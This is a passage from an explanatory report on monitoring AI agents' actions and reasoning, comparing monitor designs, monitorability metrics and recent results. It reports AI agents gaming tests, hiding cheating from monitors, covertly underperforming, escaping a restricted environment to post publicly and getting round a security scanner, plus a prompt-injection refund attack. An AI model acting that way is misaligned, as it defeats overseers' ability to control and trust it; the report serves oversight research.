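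They also varied what their own monitor could read. When it had no record of the command's effects, showing it the whole conversation instead of just the command reduced harm from 44.1% to 17.6% but increased wrongful blocks from 52.0% to 61.8%. When it saw just the command and the record of effects, harm fell to 1.0% with no wrongful blocks. Adding the whole conversation to these made the results slightly worse, with 7.8% harm and 1.0% wrongful blocks. This fits Anthropic's view that more text doesn't necessarily help. However, every dangerous task involved the loss of a file that the user hadn't asked to lose, so the monitor hardly needed to know the request. It would need to know it in ordinary work, where users sometimes ask agents to delete things.

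Anthropic has since given its monitor more facts too, though without running commands in advance. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software now checks whether there is any and passes the result to the monitor. It also checks whether the destination of a push is public. Because this information comes from the software, the monitor doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

The added context appears to help. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the monitor in response, mainly by adding such context. Among attacks Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had worked from, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic, which reported these figures,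 warns that they don't apply to ordinary use because the attacks were designed to expose weaknesses.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of how much a monitor should see, but gives no figures. A monitor needs enough context to make its decision, but each addition increases cost and delay and creates another possible route for planted instructions.

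## Monitors that also read the agent's reasoning

In the earlier example of an agent that copies a customer list to prepare a leak, a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could stop the copy if the agent had written down its aim. In early 2025, agents often stated such aims openly, but at least one of the most capable recent models does so less.

### Cheating on coding tasks in March 2025

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment with an early reasoning model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini. During training, the model received partly written programs and had to make all their tests pass. Sometimes it cheated, for example by making the testing software skip every test. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. Two such cheats spread to nearly all the training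 tasks before OpenAI noticed them and fixed the flaws that allowed them.

The researchers used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, as the monitor and compared two versions of it. The action-only version read the agent's code changes and shell commands, and the reasoning-aware version also read the agent's reasoning trace. OpenAI's chart separates the cheats that both versions caught from those that only one caught. The cheats that only the action-only version caught are "barely visible", so adding the reasoning gained many detections and lost almost none. The chart leaves out cheats that both versions missed, so it shows which version had the higher recall but not how high either one's recall was.

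The agent often wrote things like "Let's hack" before cheating, which made the monitor's job easy. OpenAI expected the advantage of reading the reasoning to grow as agents produced longer, more complex work. A reviewer who might never find one deliberate bug in 10,000 lines of code could hardly miss a statement from the agent that it was about to add one.

#### Penalising the agent's stated thoughts

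A developer might try to train an agent not to cheat by lowering its reward whenever a monitor detects cheating in its reasoning. When OpenAI tried this, the agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than an agent trained without the penalty. However, the monitor could detect almost none of the remaining cheating, because it no longer appeared in the agent's reasoning.

In this part of the experiment, the monitor read only the agent's reasoning. In the example OpenAI published, the agent's edit plainly removed the check from a test, so a monitor that also read the edit might well have caught it. The experiment shows that training can make an agent's reasoning uninformative, but not that the agent could have deceived a monitor that could see its actions.

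OpenAI recommended that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on reasoning traces. Developers who want to show users a tidier version can have a separate model rewrite the trace. An organisation that buys an agent can't easily tell whether the developer followed this advice. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers should publish, covering the quality of a model's reasoning and how well monitors work with it. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none published all four.

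### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI's announcement *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the agent, since a poor monitor can misread clear reasoning and even a good one can't extract what the agent never wrote. The announcement introduced 13 evaluations of three types from the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Melody Guan and colleagues.

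In an intervention test, researchers change something in the agent's surroundings and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the agent. For example, they add a hint to a question and compare the agent's answers with and without it. In a process test, the agent solves a problem with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems, and the monitor identifies which steps the agent took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something that researchers can establish independently, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

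Outcome-property tests matter most for auditing tool calls. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open...*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that only these tests show how useful reasoning is for detecting misbehaviour. Intervention tests show at best how well a model communicates what affected its answer. A model's reasoning might mention a hint it used but still omit that it deleted a file.

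#### A score that combines two kinds of error

The main score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives it as the product of sensitivity, which is another word for recall, and specificity, which is the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly lets through:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

In the earlier example of 100 scored runs, flagging only the high scores gave a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 5%. Multiplying recall by one minus the false positive rate gives the monitor a score of 0.70 × 0.95, or 0.665. Flagging the medium scores too gives 0.90 × 0.80, or 0.72. Flagging every run gives 1 × 0, or 0, so a monitor can't do well that way. A monitor that flags half the runs at random gets 0.25.

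The score ranks the medium threshold above the high one, even though the medium threshold produces more false alarms. An operator who reviews thousands of harmless runs for each bad one would probably prefer the high threshold. The score is useful for comparing models but is a poor guide for choosing a threshold.

Intervention tests need to account for cases where the agent would have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose an agent answers a question 30 times without a hint and picks a certain answer 6 times. With a hint towards that answer, the agent picks it 21 times out of 30. The hint therefore accounts for about 15 of the 21, and a monitor should find its influence in at least that many. If the monitor finds it in 12, its sensitivity is 12/15, or 0.8. The calculation can't show which 15 answers the hint caused, so a monitor could score 1.0 while flagging some of the wrong ones.

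Small samples can also distort the result. If a hint has no real effect, about half the questions will still seem to show a positive effect by chance, and the monitor will be penalized for missing an influence that didn't exist. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, corrected for this by using 60% of the answers to each question to decide whether the hint had a clear effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. The correction overturned their earlier finding that monitorability on a test of deliberate underperformance seemed to fall late in a training run, because too few questions from that period showed a clear effect for any score to be reliable.

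#### Useful reasoning doesn't have to be complete

An agent's reasoning may be good enough for monitoring even if it isn't a faithful account of how the agent reached its answer. Guan and colleagues give the example of an agent that does a long multiplication without writing down 2 × 2 = 4. The reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor that knows the same fact can easily follow it.

Monitoring fails when the agent's reasoning omits something the monitor can't infer, or expresses it in a form the monitor can't interpret. Both have become practical problems with recent models.

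### Reasoning, actions or both

In the December 2025 tests, OpenAI found that monitoring the reasoning was substantially more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs in almost every setting. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Monitorability was very low on a test of whether models admit to adjusting their answers to please the user.

Part of the advantage depends on what the tests ask the monitor to detect. In some intervention tests, the monitor must detect whether a hint influenced an answer to a multiple-choice question. The answer itself contains almost no information about this, so an action-only monitor has little chance. A command to delete a database, however, can show the danger without the reasoning. The average over the whole suite therefore probably overstates how much reasoning would help a monitor detect ordinary dangerous commands.

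OpenAI's action-only monitors also differ from Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), they read the results of tool calls and the agent's final output. Claude Code's software removes both. A false report of success may mislead a monitor that reads this material in much the same way that the agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it.

Monitors also benefit more from extra computation when they can read the agent's reasoning. When OpenAI let monitors think for longer about runs of its model o4-mini, their performance improved faster if they could read the model's reasoning than if they had only its actions and answers.

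Operators can also get more reasoning out of an agent afterward by asking questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" These follow-up questions improved monitorability, especially when the agent had originally reasoned very little. The improvement was smaller when the monitor could read only the agent's answer and not the reasoning behind it. An auditor who interviews an agent about what it left out of its report should therefore also save its reasoning from the interview, if the developer makes it available.

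A developer can choose a model partly for how easy its reasoning is to monitor. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax".

### GPT-6 Astra and the loss of monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI also reported that training a model by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good results) did not appear to make its reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor. OpenAI had studied only two training runs and warned that results might differ in larger ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its reasoning text and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

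The system card compares the two models using three monitors, with GPT-5.6 Sol doing the monitoring in each case.

| Monitor | What it reads besides the task | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-only | The reasoning trace | Harder to monitor at most reasoning lengths |
| Action-only | Tool calls, their results and the final output | Easier to monitor |
| Full-context | The reasoning trace, tool calls and outputs | Harder to monitor at most output lengths |

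On these tests, monitors that could read the agent's reasoning still did substantially better overall than the action-only monitor, but reading the reasoning helps less than it used to.

Most of the decline in the reasoning-only results comes from Astra writing shorter reasoning than Sol and more often leaving it empty or nearly so. On sabotage tasks and on coding tasks that agents can only pass by cheating, the difference largely disappears when OpenAI compares longer traces of the same length. The difference persists on a test involving destructive actions, which is worrying for anyone auditing tool calls. In that test, the researchers' change to the task influenced Astra's actions, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

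On the impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as an ordinary way of organising the code, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as necessarily deliberate concealment, but a monitor would have trouble with it either way.

The better action-only results reflect a real improvement on two sets of questions, where Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. On the sabotage tasks, however, Astra was easier to catch because it hid its work less skilfully. On two other tests, the difference came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

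When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, monitors that read its actions caught sabotage much more often than one that read only its reasoning, but OpenAI's monitors, including one that read the whole run, mostly failed to detect deliberate underperformance. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Tomek Korbak, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying that the monitors it uses in practice, which read both reasoning and actions, still work reliably. That fairly describes many of the sabotage results but overstates how well the monitors detect underperformance. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra trying to underperform covertly.

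#### Missing and abbreviated reasoning

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested some of the abilities that could make Astra harder to monitor. It estimated that Astra, without writing any reasoning, could solve half of the mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. If the estimate is roughly right, an agent can now make fairly complicated decisions without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read.

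AISI also found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than its predecessors. Its reasoning is generally understandable but contains more unclear phrases. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

Organisations that rely on summaries of Astra's reasoning have a more immediate problem, because the summaries can be missing. AISI could read the full reasoning in some of its tests, but it also checked the summaries that ordinary users get through OpenAI's API. According to OpenAI, up to 80% of these were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A company that relied on them would have been able to monitor only the agent's actions for much of the run.

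#### Disagreement about the cause

The cause matters because it affects whether the decline will continue. OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to greater capability, and is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct training pressure on the reasoning. It is also confident that changes to the model's architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* questions whether capability explains everything, because the decline is larger than past trends would suggest. It also notes that Astra gained control over its reasoning during reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had earlier reported that this training reduced such control.

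Looped models, which pass their internal calculations through the same layers several times before producing each word, could be harder to monitor because they may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested this on small models with an adjustable number of loops. When they told a model to conceal a hint in logic problems, raising the number of loops from four to eight cut its monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8%. The score also fell from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering questions, but stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. Looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

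These results are noisy. The researchers selected questions on which the hint appeared to help, without applying Guan and colleagues' correction, and they had only four answers per question in each condition. The largest model in the test of loop numbers had 2.6 billion parameters, so the test is weak evidence about a model like Astra.

OpenAI expects that if its next models show similar declines, it would soon be significantly less confident that its current monitoring can detect many forms of misaligned behaviour. It is looking for ways to reverse the trend and for alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activity.

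### Whether control over reasoning makes it harder to monitor

A model needs some control over its reasoning text to hide things there, so researchers treat that control as an early warning sign. They measure it by giving the model an instruction, such as to avoid a certain word in its reasoning, and checking whether it complies. OpenAI reports that in reasoning traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%.

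In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) tested whether models with more control are harder to monitor. They measured 12 models on eight instructions about reasoning and on six of the monitorability evaluations from Guan and colleagues. They ranked the models on each measure and calculated how well the rankings agreed, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

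The relationship between a model's control over its reasoning and its monitorability depended on the kind of control. On a process test with physics questions, models that were good at adding things to their reasoning (such as numbering every sentence) or changing its style (such as writing in Spanish) tended to be easier to monitor, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.74. Models that were good at leaving things out tended to be harder to monitor, with correlations of −0.55 for avoiding a given word and −0.37 for avoiding the first person. A test with hints showed the same pattern more weakly. In other tests, the relationship was weak or mixed, and in one, every kind of control correlated with higher monitorability.

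These correlations are suggestive at best because they come from only 12 models. Several tests also put most models near the maximum or minimum score, so small errors could change the rankings. Still, the pattern makes some sense, because an agent hides an aim by leaving it out of its reasoning, and being able to write in capital letters doesn't obviously help with that. A single score for control combines these different abilities.

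Some low scores for control may also reflect habit more than inability. Two of the models began their reasoning with "Okay" almost every time, even when told to write in a way that ruled it out. When Van Deventer and colleagues prevented them from starting with their usual words, average compliance rose from 7.8% to 25.4% in one model and from 2.9% to 22.5% in the other. A low score therefore doesn't prove that an agent can't control what it writes. Astra's high score also doesn't prove that it hides things in ordinary work, since the study didn't test whether any of the models deliberately misled a monitor.

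### When reasoning informs the monitor and when it persuades it

OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitors judge different things, which may be why OpenAI's results seem to conflict with Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's text from auto mode's monitor. That monitor did worse on overeager actions when it had more to read. It has to judge whether the user authorised an action, and it can check the user's messages directly, whereas the agent's reasoning is poor evidence of authorisation. In OpenAI's tests, the monitor often has to judge why an agent did something, and the reasoning may be the only evidence available.

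An admission in the reasoning also deserves more trust than an excuse. If an agent writes that it will skip the tests because the bug is too hard to fix, the monitor can check the log for skipped tests. A claim that skipping the tests is standard practice shows only that the agent has a justification. A monitor that reads everything at once has to give the admission a lot of weight and the excuse very little, and weaker monitors in particular seem to do this poorly.

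An action-only monitor is therefore the better choice when an action is dangerous whatever the agent intended, such as a force-push or a deletion of customer data. It is also safer if the monitor is much less capable than the agent or if the agent reads a lot of untrusted text. An agent can repeat a planted instruction in its reasoning, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would then see the instruction even if the software keeps tool results from it. An action-only monitor may also be the only real option if the developer provides only summaries of the reasoning or the agent seldom writes any.

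A reasoning-aware monitor is more useful when the same action could be innocent or harmful. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that performs badly in AI safety research. From its actions alone, a monitor can't determine whether it was incapable or underperforming on purpose. A subtle bug in a long program is ambiguous in the same way, as is the copied customer list. The reasoning helps most if the agent reasons at length and its developer hasn't trained it to avoid incriminating statements. The monitor also needs to be capable enough to check the agent's excuses against the log.

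### Running both monitors separately

Many organisations will have agents that take both kinds of action. They can run an action-only monitor and a reasoning-aware monitor on the same run, without giving either one the other's verdict. The reasoning-aware monitor can raise an alarm that the action-only monitor missed, but it can't cancel an alarm that the action-only monitor raised. An excuse in the agent's reasoning then can't stop the system from blocking a dangerous command, while an admission can still prompt a closer look.

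Suppose that, out of 100 bad runs, the action-only monitor catches 70, the reasoning-aware monitor catches 80, and 60 are caught by both. Together they catch 90. If each monitor flags 1% of harmless runs, the pair flags between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they flag the same ones. The pair has higher recall than either monitor alone, but the comparison is a little unfair, because the reasoning-aware monitor might also catch 90 bad runs if its operator lowered its threshold until it flagged 2% of harmless ones. Whether both monitors are worth running depends on how different their mistakes are.

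In March 2025, a separate action-only monitor would have added very little, because the reasoning-aware monitor caught nearly everything the action-only monitor caught. The case for a separate monitor is stronger with an agent like Astra, which writes down less of its reasoning and gives more plausible reasons when it does. The evidence for separate monitors is still mostly indirect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends reasoning monitoring as one layer that complements other methods, which allows for separate monitors but doesn't require them.

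The operator also has to decide what to do when the monitors disagree. If the action-only monitor alone objects, a person can check the agent's explanation against the log and the user's instructions. If the reasoning-aware monitor alone objects, the agent may have considered a bad option and dropped it, so blocking its next harmless command would often be a mistake. The operator would do better to watch the rest of the run closely and require approval for anything the agent can't undo.

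Separate monitors also let the operator track how many bad runs only the reasoning-aware monitor catches. If that number falls after the developer releases a new model, the model's reasoning may have become less informative. The number could also fall because the new model misbehaves less, or more obviously, so the operator should give the old and new models the same test tasks before drawing a conclusion.

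## Checking each step or the whole run

An operator must decide when a monitor gives its verdict, as well as what it may read. The monitor can judge every call before it runs, judge only the calls with lasting effects, keep a running assessment, or read the whole run afterwards. An early verdict can prevent harm but rests on less evidence.

The table compares these options for a hypothetical run of 200 calls in which each call and its result use 1,000 tokens. A model that reuses its earlier processing would need less computation than the repeated readings suggest.

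| When the monitor judges | What it can stop | What it can't see | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every call, without the history | Any single call | Harm spread over several calls | 0.2 million |
| Before every call, with the history | Any single call | What the agent will do next | 20 million |
| Before 18 consequential calls and the final message, with the history | The effects of those calls | Trouble in the other calls, until it affects one of the 18 | 2 million |
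| Continuously, as a running score | The rest of a run that is going wrong | Failures too quick or quiet to raise the score | None to 20 million |
| After the run | Nothing in that run | Anything the log doesn't contain | 0.2 million |

### Judging every call before it runs

A monitor that checks every call can stop the first harmful one, but the longer the run, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. Auto mode's monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls. If its errors are independent, about 55% of 200-call runs contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996^200), as do 98% of 1,000-call runs. To keep that share to 5% for 200-call runs, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one call in 3,900.

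In practice, a monitor's errors are probably not independent. A monitor that wrongly treats a legitimate server as suspicious will flag every call the agent makes to it. This concentrates the false alarms in fewer runs, but the average is still 0.8 per run of 200 calls.

Repeated checks also give the monitor more chances to catch a bad run. If it misses 17% of dangerous actions and a run contains two, it will miss both only about 3% of the time, again assuming its errors are independent. That assumption is less likely to hold here, since a monitor that misreads the user's permission once will probably misread it the same way again.

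An operator can instead set a limit on errors for the run as a whole. *Learn then Bet* (2026) trains a monitor on complete runs but lets it see only the run so far when it makes a decision. An error budget controls how many false interventions the operator accepts in exchange for catching more failures. *StepSafe* (2026) points out that a monitor trained for single steps learns mostly from trivial decisions, because safe steps far outnumber the ones that need intervention.

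#### When single calls look normal

Checking calls one at a time works poorly if each call is reasonable and only the sequence is wrong. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studied runs in which an agent used only legitimate tools for purposes such as stealing data or deleting logs. It computed nine measures of individual steps, including how uncertain a model was about the step and whether earlier evidence supported it, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. When a model instead scored completed runs for departures from the user's task, the AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99.

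This comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of the history, because the two methods also tested for different things. The nine measures were meant to detect odd steps, while the second method compared the agent's behaviour with the user's request. A monitor given one call and the user's request might have done better than 0.73.

#### Stopping at the right time

A monitor with access to the history still has to decide when to intervene. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PASTABench*, tested how well monitors do this on 1,139 simulated runs, each of which became dangerous. In each run, they marked the first visible sign of danger and the step at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. A monitor had to stop the agent between those two points and name the type of risk. In one run, the software warned that certain files were critical, and the agent later ordered their deletion without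 confirmation.

GPT-4o, the best of 16 models, stopped the agent on time and named the risk correctly in 40.7% of runs. On average, the models stopped the agent before any sign of danger in 46.6% of runs and too late in 0.4%. When only timing counts, GPT-4o succeeded in 68.2% of runs, so part of the difficulty was naming the risk.

Most of these models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current monitors, but the researchers' explanation for some of the errors may still apply to cheap monitors. When they removed openly alarming words from the runs, the open-weight models (those anyone can download) lost most of their ability to anticipate harm, while the leading closed models kept theirs. A monitor that reacts to words like "critical" will interrupt a lot of careful work.

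### Judging only consequential actions

Many of an agent's calls only read or search, so a monitor can skip them and check only the few that have lasting effects. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls these boundary actions. A boundary action changes another system, sends information to someone, delivers the final result, or creates, edits or deletes something that will remain after the run. The classification depends on what a call could do, so the same shell tool can produce both boundary actions and ordinary ones.

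The runs in their test averaged about 25 tool calls and a final message. Only about two of those calls were boundary actions. With the same proportions, a monitor would judge about 18 calls and the final message in a 200-call run. If it still made errors 0.4% of the time, the chance of a false alarm would fall from 55% to about 7%. Its error rate would probably be higher, though, because the calls it no longer judges include most of the easy ones.

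#### Tracing the reason for an action

The monitor judges only the boundary action but reads everything that led to it, apart from the agent's reasoning. One run shows why it needs this history. An agent checking a shop's refunds received a tool result containing a planted claim that an earlier refund had never reached the customer. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, accepted the claim and issued another refund of $3,612.59. It also finished the rest of the task and listed the refund in its report. A monitor that saw only the refund would have found a real order and a correct amount.

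Liu and colleagues' method, Path-Aligned Attribution, uses a model to extract from the user's request what the user asked for and allowed. The model then divides the pending action into parts, such as the operation, the recipient and the amount. For each part, it looks for where the value came from and where the decision to use it came from. In the refund case, the agent could reasonably copy an amount from a tool result, but the tool result was not an authorized source for the decision that the shop owed the money.

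Ordinary code checks that every passage the model quotes appears in the record. If part of the action depends on a source that an attacker could have written, the model then assesses whether the user's task justified using the source that way and whether the source materially changed the action. The method blocks an unjustified, material influence if the source steered the agent without authority or conflicts with other evidence.

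#### Results at the boundary

The researchers tested the method on 479 pairs of runs by Claude Code and Codex. One run in each pair was harmless, and the other was the same task with planted content that made the agent do something the user hadn't authorised. Together the runs contained 3,112 boundary actions. The false positive rate in the table is the share of actions that were blocked even though they did nothing to advance an attack.

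| Agent | Model used by the monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1% | 6.0% |
| Codex | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.0% | 7.7% |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 21.9% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 67.9% | 14.0% |

With Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier method called ARGUS had a recall of only 44% to 47%, partly because it gives no verdict on final messages, which the test counted as letting them through. On tool calls alone, its recall was 75% to 78%, compared with 87% for the new method. ARGUS also blocked 20% to 48% of the other calls, while the new method blocked 7%.

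With Claude Sonnet 5, the new method's first block was on an action that advanced the attack in 88% to 89% of attacked runs. It also interrupted 5% to 7% of the harmless runs that had something to interrupt, and withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of harmless runs.

Those interruptions would be more frequent in longer runs. With a false positive rate of 6% and independent errors, a run with 19 boundary actions would have a 69% chance of at least one wrongful block. Judging fewer actions therefore doesn't stop false positives from accumulating unless the monitor is also very accurate on the actions it still judges.

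Liu and colleagues replayed saved runs, so they don't know what the agents would have done after being blocked. They also didn't compare their procedure with one model call given the same history, so it's unclear how much the procedure adds. The attacks targeted the agent, not the monitor. The labels covered only planted content, so the results don't show how well the method catches overeager actions.

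Choosing which calls not to check is also risky, as Shavit found when he exempted the tool for fetching web pages. Liu and colleagues used a model to find boundary actions in finished records and may have missed ambiguous ones, but a live system has to identify these actions as they come up. A boundary monitor also won't flag an agent for reading private files it doesn't need, unless the agent later does something with them.

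### Keeping a running assessment

A running assessment carries a score from one step to the next, so several slightly odd steps can together trigger an alarm. *AgentTether* (2026) measures how far each action's meaning is from the user's task and averages recent scores, so that one exploratory step doesn't trigger an intervention. It is most sensitive to destructive actions, and it waits after an alarm before raising another. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) applies fixed rules before each action instead of relying on a model's judgement. The rules use a graph of the agent's actions and the sequence of phases they belong to.

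#### Role, goal and evidence

He and colleagues divide what the user authorised into the agent's role (what it may do), its goal and the evidence it may rely on. Before the run, a model lists what the agent must accomplish and what would show that it had done so. At each step, one model call fills in a form on whether the latest action fits the role and advances the goal, whether the evidence supports it, and whether the agent is carrying on after finishing the task.

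Code converts the answers into three deviations, r, g and e, each between 0 and 1, and combines them:

u = a₁r + a₂g + a₃e + 0.25φ

The weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ add up to 1. The term φ is zero unless all three deviations exceed 0.4, so it raises the score when an agent is moderately off course in every respect. A second formula adds up the scores over time:

new total = γ × old total + u

Suppose γ is 0.8, and an agent that should fix one setting gradually starts reviewing the rest of the configuration. If each step scores 0.2, the total rises to 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and 0.67. After five steps, it exceeds the total from a single odd step scoring 0.6. The monitor raises an alarm if either the latest score or the total crosses its threshold. Additional rules can raise an alarm when the deviation persists or gets worse.

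Since code does the arithmetic, an auditor can see which deviation caused an alarm and at which step. The model can still fill in the form wrongly. It also receives the earlier steps each time, so each check takes more computation as the run grows.

He and colleagues tested this on 248 runs of desktop, financial and clinical tasks. In 81 of the runs, the agent departed from the user's task at a known step. With either GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B as its model, the monitor achieved an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, above 93% on each set of tasks. It raised no alarm in at least 95.8% of harmless runs.

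The monitor was much less reliable on 87 runs in which the agent's actions all seemed to fit the task, but it left work undone, relied on weak evidence or carried on after finishing. Across the three sets of tasks and three models, F1 ranged from 0% to 98.4%, with a median of 18.2%. The high scores came from desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows that the task is complete. Reading a financial report leaves no such sign, so the monitor couldn't easily tell a careful second look from pointless activity. Plans that specify the evidence of completion, such as a passing test, should make this easier.

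The average run had only 7.9 steps, so the test provides little evidence about runs of hundreds of calls, where mistakes in the form would have more time to accumulate.

#### CURA's alarm for failing runs

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, built a running alarm that makes no language model calls. It is designed to flag failing runs, whether or not the agent has done anything unauthorised. They tested it on an agent that operated a desktop computer and failed 71 of 361 tasks. The agent claimed success at the end of 64 of those failures.

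The alarm uses six signals:

- how often the agent has recently written phrases such as "not working"
- how unusual the step's duration, length and effect on the screen are
- how far the next screen differs from what successful runs would suggest
- how much text the agent produces
- how its visits are spread over different screens
- how new the current screen is

Code adds these into a score S, measured against typical values from successful runs, and updates a total W:

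new W = the larger of 0 and (old W + S − 0.5)

An ordinary step with a score of 0 lowers the total by 0.5, while a step with a score of 1.5 raises it by 1. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold, which was 16.97 in the main test, so it would take 17 steps in a row scoring 1.5 to trigger it. A run that ended after ten steps would need an average score of about 2.2 to do so.

Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs, so that with 95% confidence at most 10% of such runs would have a false alarm. Because this limit applies to the whole run, it directly accounts for errors accumulating across steps, but it holds only for runs like those used to set the threshold. When a stronger model wrote the agent's plans, the false alarm rate tripled.

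At this threshold, the alarm caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and flagged 6.6% of successful runs. In a stricter test on runs not used for calibration, it caught 41% of failures. An alarm based only on the amount of text the agent had produced caught 34%. The advantage was larger when the limit on false alarms was 20% (56% against 38%), but there was none at 5%.

The alarm caught 61% of failures on tasks involving several applications, where the agent often struggled for a long time. It caught none on media-player and document tasks, where the agent tended to finish quickly and confidently with the wrong result. An auditor needs to check the agent's final claim on those tasks.

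Stopping every flagged run would have cut the share of tasks completed from 80.3% to 72.3% in a replay with a similar threshold. Kumar and colleagues had more success using the alarm to trigger correction by a stronger model. When they reran 70 of the failed tasks this way with a more sensitive threshold, the alarm went off in 38, and 23 of the tasks succeeded. Rerunning all 70 with the stronger model as planner also led to 23 successes.

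#### Announcing a new approach and repeating the old one

CURA also measures mismatches between what the agent declares and what it does, which Kumar and colleagues call a "say-do gap". It counts a gap when the agent's reasoning contains one of 16 set phrases, such as "different approach", but its action repeats one of the previous three. For example, an agent might write that it will try another way to open a menu and then click the same spot again. The check needs no model or plan, so it would be easy to run after every step.

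The live alarm doesn't use the say-do gap, however. The gap contributes only to a score that Kumar and colleagues calculate after the run. There is little evidence that it helps. The score had an AUROC of 0.794 when it used only the run's length and the amount of text, and 0.797 when it also used the say-do gap, the rate of the set phrases and the rate of Escape key presses. The full score had an AUROC of 0.828, which wasn't significantly better than the 0.802 for the amount of text alone.

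A say-do gap can also have an innocent explanation. The agent may click again because a page was slow to load, and a phrase search can label a passing thought as a decision, as the poker study showed. Such a gap is therefore better used to flag a step for review than to stop a run.

#### OpenAI's monitor for long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what led the company to monitor sequences of actions. It had given some employees access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, it was told to post its results only to the company's Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then posted the results publicly on GitHub.

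In another incident, the agent tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem, and when a security scanner blocked it, it took further steps to get around the scanner. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the outcome would not be. The agent had explained what it was doing in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so a monitor that read those might have noticed the behavior without analyzing the sequence.

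OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the run as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a safety limit or doing something the user has ruled out. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. Some false alarms are tolerable because a pause is milder than ending the run, but this approach depends on the user examining the session properly.

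OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI didn't publish a recall or false positive rate, and the model didn't always attempt the same thing in the rerun.

The severity ratings also seem lenient. In one missed case, the agent issued a command to end every process it had permission to end in its computing environment, which did nothing only because it timed out. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after restoring limited access.

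### Reading the whole run afterwards

Once a run has ended, a monitor can check things it couldn't check earlier, such as whether the agent carried out the last step of its plan and whether its report is true. It can also connect an early action with a much later one. It can't prevent harm done during the run, but an operator can still revoke a password, restore a backup or withhold the agent's work.

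Even a complete log of one run can't settle every question. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives the example of an assistant that tells a customer an address belonging to someone else. If the address could just as well be the customer's own, the record looks the same in both cases. Xu expresses the limit in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that the monitor lets through:

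best possible balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

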